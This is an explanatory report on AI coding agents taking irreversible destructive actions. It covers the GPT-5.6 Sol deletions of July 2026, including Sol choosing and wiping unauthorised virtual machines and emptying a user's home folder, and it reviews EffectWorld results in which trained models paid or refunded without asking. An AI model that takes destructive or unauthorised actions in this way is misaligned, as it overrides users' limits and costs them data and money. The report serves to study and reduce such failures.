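The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. OpenAI trained the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to avoid overwriting data even without those instructions, while also making them more autonomous. The table shows how often each model preserved the user's data, and how often it both preserved the data and completed the task correctly.

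| Model | Preserved the data | Preserved the data and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol failed to preserve the data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two models look equally good on the combined score because Sol completed slightly more of the tasks in which it did no damage. The scores do not show how much of the difference in data loss comes from dropping the cautious instructions, but Zhang's time-travel stories suggest that a reminder at the moment of action can matter a lot.

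### The deletions of July 2026

Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.5 each continue recorded internal coding sessions from the same points. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor graded what the two models did. According to the system card, published on July 9, 2026, Sol took actions of the second-highest severity more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

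It traced most of this behaviour to the model being too eager to finish and reading instructions too generously, assuming it may do anything not clearly prohibited. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost.

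Reports from outside the company soon followed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on his Mac when the agent ran an `rm -rf` command. Another user's screenshot showed a message from the agent admitting that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which emptied a database's tables.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found a common pattern. The user had given the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox or a feature called auto review. To set up a temporary folder, the agent tried to redefine `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake. Presumably the new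 definition had not taken effect when the deletion ran, so the command reached the user's real files.

An agent can make this mistake even if it is careful with users' data. If it believes it is deleting its own scratch files, a learned reluctance to delete other people's work doesn't apply. A habit of asking first might not help either, since few people would want to approve the removal of every temporary folder. Sol scored high on OpenAI's tests of asking for confirmation, with 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. The simulated user in the published training edits files inside the project, and an agent can learn to respect those edits without learning to check where a variable points.

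The explanation covers the most common case but not every report. It doesn't fit the emptied database or the internal case with the virtual machines, where Sol knew it was deleting machines but guessed which ones to delete.

Sottiaux, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, said OpenAI was updating the model's standing instructions, steering more users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards to the software around the model. He called such deletions extremely rare and promised a detailed post-mortem.

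Accounts of the later fixes are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that deletion commands now check their target first and that users can no longer accidentally turn on full access. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables and gave it further safety training. If that training took place, it probably did not protect Codex users in the first weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated models dated August 6, notes that Codex was still running the July versions of Sol and Luna. The early protection must therefore have come mainly from instructions, permissions and software.

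Some of that protection existed before the deletions. According to OpenAI, a sandbox by default keeps Codex from editing files outside the current project and cuts off its network access. Auto review checks for high-risk actions and rejects them, much as the blocker did in the Atari experiments. Shumer has acknowledged using full-access mode. Both safeguards limit what the agent can do, which gives users a reason to switch them off, and neither depends on the agent detecting its own mistakes in advance.

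At least one user has since blamed a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, for more than $10,000 in damage. The user, lasertiger, filed the report on the Codex project's public issue page under the title *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. Nobody appears to have confirmed the account, and a single complaint doesn't show how often such damage happens.

### Labelling tools by whether their effects can be undone

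Sol could tell a delete command from a read command, but a command's name does not always show whether its effects are permanent. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built EffectWorld, which consists of a simulated office and a simulated online shop where every tool has an explicit label for whether its effects can be undone.

| Label | Office example | Shop example | Rule for the agent |
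|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Estimate a delivery time | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Find events | Search for products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move an event | Add an item to the cart | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email | Pay, cancel an order, request a refund | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

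The choice between the last two labels depends on an action's consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but counts as destructive because the sender can't make the recipients forget it. A separate label records whether doing something twice has the same result as doing it once. Cancelling an order twice does no extra harm, but sending an email twice does.

The labels let a program judge an agent's conduct without a human reviewer. The program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office or shop and checks that the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call, that the agent never repeated a write when doing so would create a duplicate, and that it read the current state before changing it. A task counts as a success only if the agent also reaches the goal and changes nothing else.

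The agents see each tool's name, description and inputs, but normally not the labels. They also get written instructions, which include a rule to confirm before any irreversible action. Kovalenko and Redchych mainly studied Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on correct runs in the office, mixed with public examples of tool use, and tested it on three sets of tasks.

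- On familiar kinds of office task, success rose from 53% to 99%.
- On a harder set with the same tools, some new kinds of task and some irrelevant tools, it rose from 52% to 81%.
- In the shop, whose tools never appeared in training, it rose from 74% to 83%.

Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 familiar office tasks, even though its instructions forbade them. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training on correct runs, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls.

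Asking for confirmation did not solve the problem of wrong targets. On the harder set, a trained model deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases where two events had the same title and only the date distinguished them. The simulated user approves anything it recognises as a proposal, including a proposal to delete the wrong event. A real person might notice the error, but only if the agent gives the date as well as the title and the person reads it.

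### Penalising bad calls

The labels also let Kovalenko and Redchych produce examples of bad conduct automatically. They stopped a correct run partway and wrote two next steps, one good and one bad. In one pair, for instance, the agent asks "Shall I cancel this meeting?" in the good step and cancels it without asking in the bad one. Other pairs contrast an efficient step with a wasteful one, and the researchers confirmed that a call was wasteful by removing it and checking that the outcome stayed the same. They made 7,580 pairs in all, covering 18 kinds of mistake.

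This avoids the difficulty of finding the faulty step in a long failed run, because everything before the bad step is sound. It also gives the bad step a genuine minus sign, unlike the warnings in training text. One of the methods, unlikelihood training, adds this loss for each token of the bad step:

−log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 2.3, and if p is 0.01, the loss is about 0.01. Training therefore strongly suppresses bad steps the model is likely to take and has little effect on unlikely ones. A second method, NPO, uses a frozen copy of the model to limit the suppression. A third, DPO, raises the probability of the good step relative to the bad one.

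Every method started from the same model, which had already been trained on good examples. A control model was trained further for the same number of steps on good examples only. The table shows the results in the shop, which had 547 tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Good examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| More good examples (control) | 83.7% | 24 |
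| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on the full set of pairs did not raise task completion above the control with any of the three methods, either in the shop or on the harder office tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model learned from the good examples, while the bad ones mainly changed how readily it called a tool.

Some of the losses came from actions that resembled a penalised one. The pairs discouraged doing things one at a time when a single call could do them together. In the shop, the model trained with unlikelihood then dropped from 96% to 30% success on tasks that involved adding several items to a cart.

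The conclusion is about completing tasks, but the last column matters more for irreversible harm. DPO cut unconfirmed destructive calls from 24 to 5, and the DPO-trained model committed no safety violations on the harder office tasks. This may be real caution, though the model completed about a fifth fewer tasks than the control. But the untrained model did nearly as well on confirmation in the shop and completed more tasks, so the penalties seem to have repaired damage from the earlier training.

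The counts are also unstable. When the researchers repeated NPO with a different random seed, the number of unconfirmed calls rose from 16 to 53. They did not repeat DPO, so its count of 5 might also change with a different seed.

In an earlier attempt, the researchers mistakenly also penalised the tokens that close a tool call, which appear in both good and bad steps, and scaled the losses incorrectly. The models trained with NPO and DPO then left between 29% and 68% of their tool calls unfinished. The training curves did not reveal this, because the penalty had fallen to zero as intended. The researchers discovered the problem only when they let the models act.

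### The habit of asking in an unfamiliar shop

The most worrying result in the table is that training that eliminated unconfirmed destructive calls in the office increased them from 7 to 24 in the shop. Another version of the model, trained on public data that the researchers had not yet cleaned, made 37.

| Qwen3-4B | Office, 498 familiar tasks | Shop, 547 tasks with unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
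| Before training | 94 | 7 |
| After training on good examples | 0 | 24 to 37 |

Performance fell most on purchases, where the untrained model handled 75% of cases correctly and the trained models handled 21% to 39%. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases, and in one example the model paid again when the user objected to the wording of its answer.

Kovalenko and Redchych write in their summary that the habit carried over only partly, but in their conclusion that confirming transferred in none of the model families they tested. The conclusion fits the numbers better. The untrained model already tended to ask before spending money. Training on office tasks tied asking to particular tools, such as the one for deleting events, and weakened the model's broader habit of asking.

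Three smaller models showed the same pattern. Before training, they made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, and afterwards 45, 6 and 39. These comparisons are less informative because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so they would seldom have bought anything, with or without permission.

As a remedy, the researchers wrote each tool's label into its description. They also gave the office tools different names in a third of the office runs, to keep the model from tying the habit to a name. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could easily be chance, but the share of purchases handled correctly rose from 32% to 50%. The researchers suspect that the training needed many more names, and suggest renaming every tool in every run or adding a third setting.

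Teaching the model one kind of restraint weakened another. To stop it from calling tools that did not suit a request, the researchers added examples of politely declining. On an outside test, the model then declined as well as the untrained model did. But in the shop, its unconfirmed destructive calls jumped to 64, and it nearly always issued refunds without asking. Deciding whether a tool fits is a separate skill from deciding whether to ask first, and the added examples seem to have taught the model to use a suitable tool immediately.

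The simulated shop is small and its user always agrees, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a real business. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. Still, a developer who had tested this model only on the office tools would have seen a perfect record and had no reason to expect its failures elsewhere.

### Whole failed runs and written rules

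Other methods learn from complete failures. As Kovalenko and Redchych describe them, NAT fine-tunes a model on failed runs labeled as failures, and ETO pairs an agent's own failures with successful runs and applies DPO to the pairs.

NAT works like a warning placed on a text, so it succeeds only if the model keeps marked and unmarked behaviour separate. ETO contrasts failure with success directly, but it compares whole runs, so it does not show which step was at fault. It also needs the agent to fail first, which is acceptable only in a sandbox. Kovalenko and Redchych did not run either method in EffectWorld, so there is no direct evidence that pairs built around a single step work better.

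AutoSpec derives rules from labelled traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. A developer can read such a rule before relying on it, and software can enforce it outside the model, where later training cannot weaken it. A rule restricting deletions to the project folder would have prevented the loss of a user's personal files, whatever the agent believed about `$HOME`. But a rule derived from past traces covers only the kinds of failure that appear in them, and a rule that is too broad will block ordinary work.

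Changing the tools can also help. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Jiapeng Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the result of the first attempt was still uncertain or the request had arrived twice. Idempotency keys, which let a service recognise and ignore a repeated request, cut one such rate from 28% to 4%. Similarly, `rm -rf` bypasses the computer's trash folder, so a tool that moved files there instead would make many mistaken deletions recoverable.

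### Tendencies that outlast the data and the training

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an older one, the teacher. This is called distillation. A distillation study from April 2026 found that students inherited their teacher's tendency to delete things it shouldn't, even after researchers filtered the training data to remove every run that contained a deletion.

This differs from the robot benchmarks, where removing the unsafe runs usually made agents safer. One possible reason is that a teacher's habits also affect its ordinary choices, such as how readily it acts before looking, and a student that copies those choices closely may also learn the teacher's unsafe behavior. Searching the training data for dangerous commands isn't enough to establish that the student is safe. That requires testing what the student does when it has the chance to delete something.

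The effects of safety training can persist too. In a study from March 2026, agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. This is more encouraging than the results for penalised Atari agents, which relapsed as they went on learning, and for EffectWorld's model, which stopped asking before a purchase.

Those agents used emulated tools, meaning that a language model made up the responses of the email program or file system. An emulator may miss the kind of detail that caused the July deletions, such as a variable that still holds its old value.

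### Agents that may quit

An agent that is unsure whether an action is safe can also stop. The mentor proofs give formal guarantees for agents that ask for help, but an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) let 12 language models quit tasks that used emulated tools. When the models were explicitly told to quit if a situation seemed risky, average safety rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

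The method is one of the easiest to adopt because it needs no examples of failure and no further training. It relies on the agent noticing that something is wrong. Sol might have quit when it could not find the three virtual machines, because the missing names were a clear sign of trouble, but an agent that is confident it is deleting a temporary folder has no such sign. Quitting can also do harm if the agent is halfway through a job such as moving a database.
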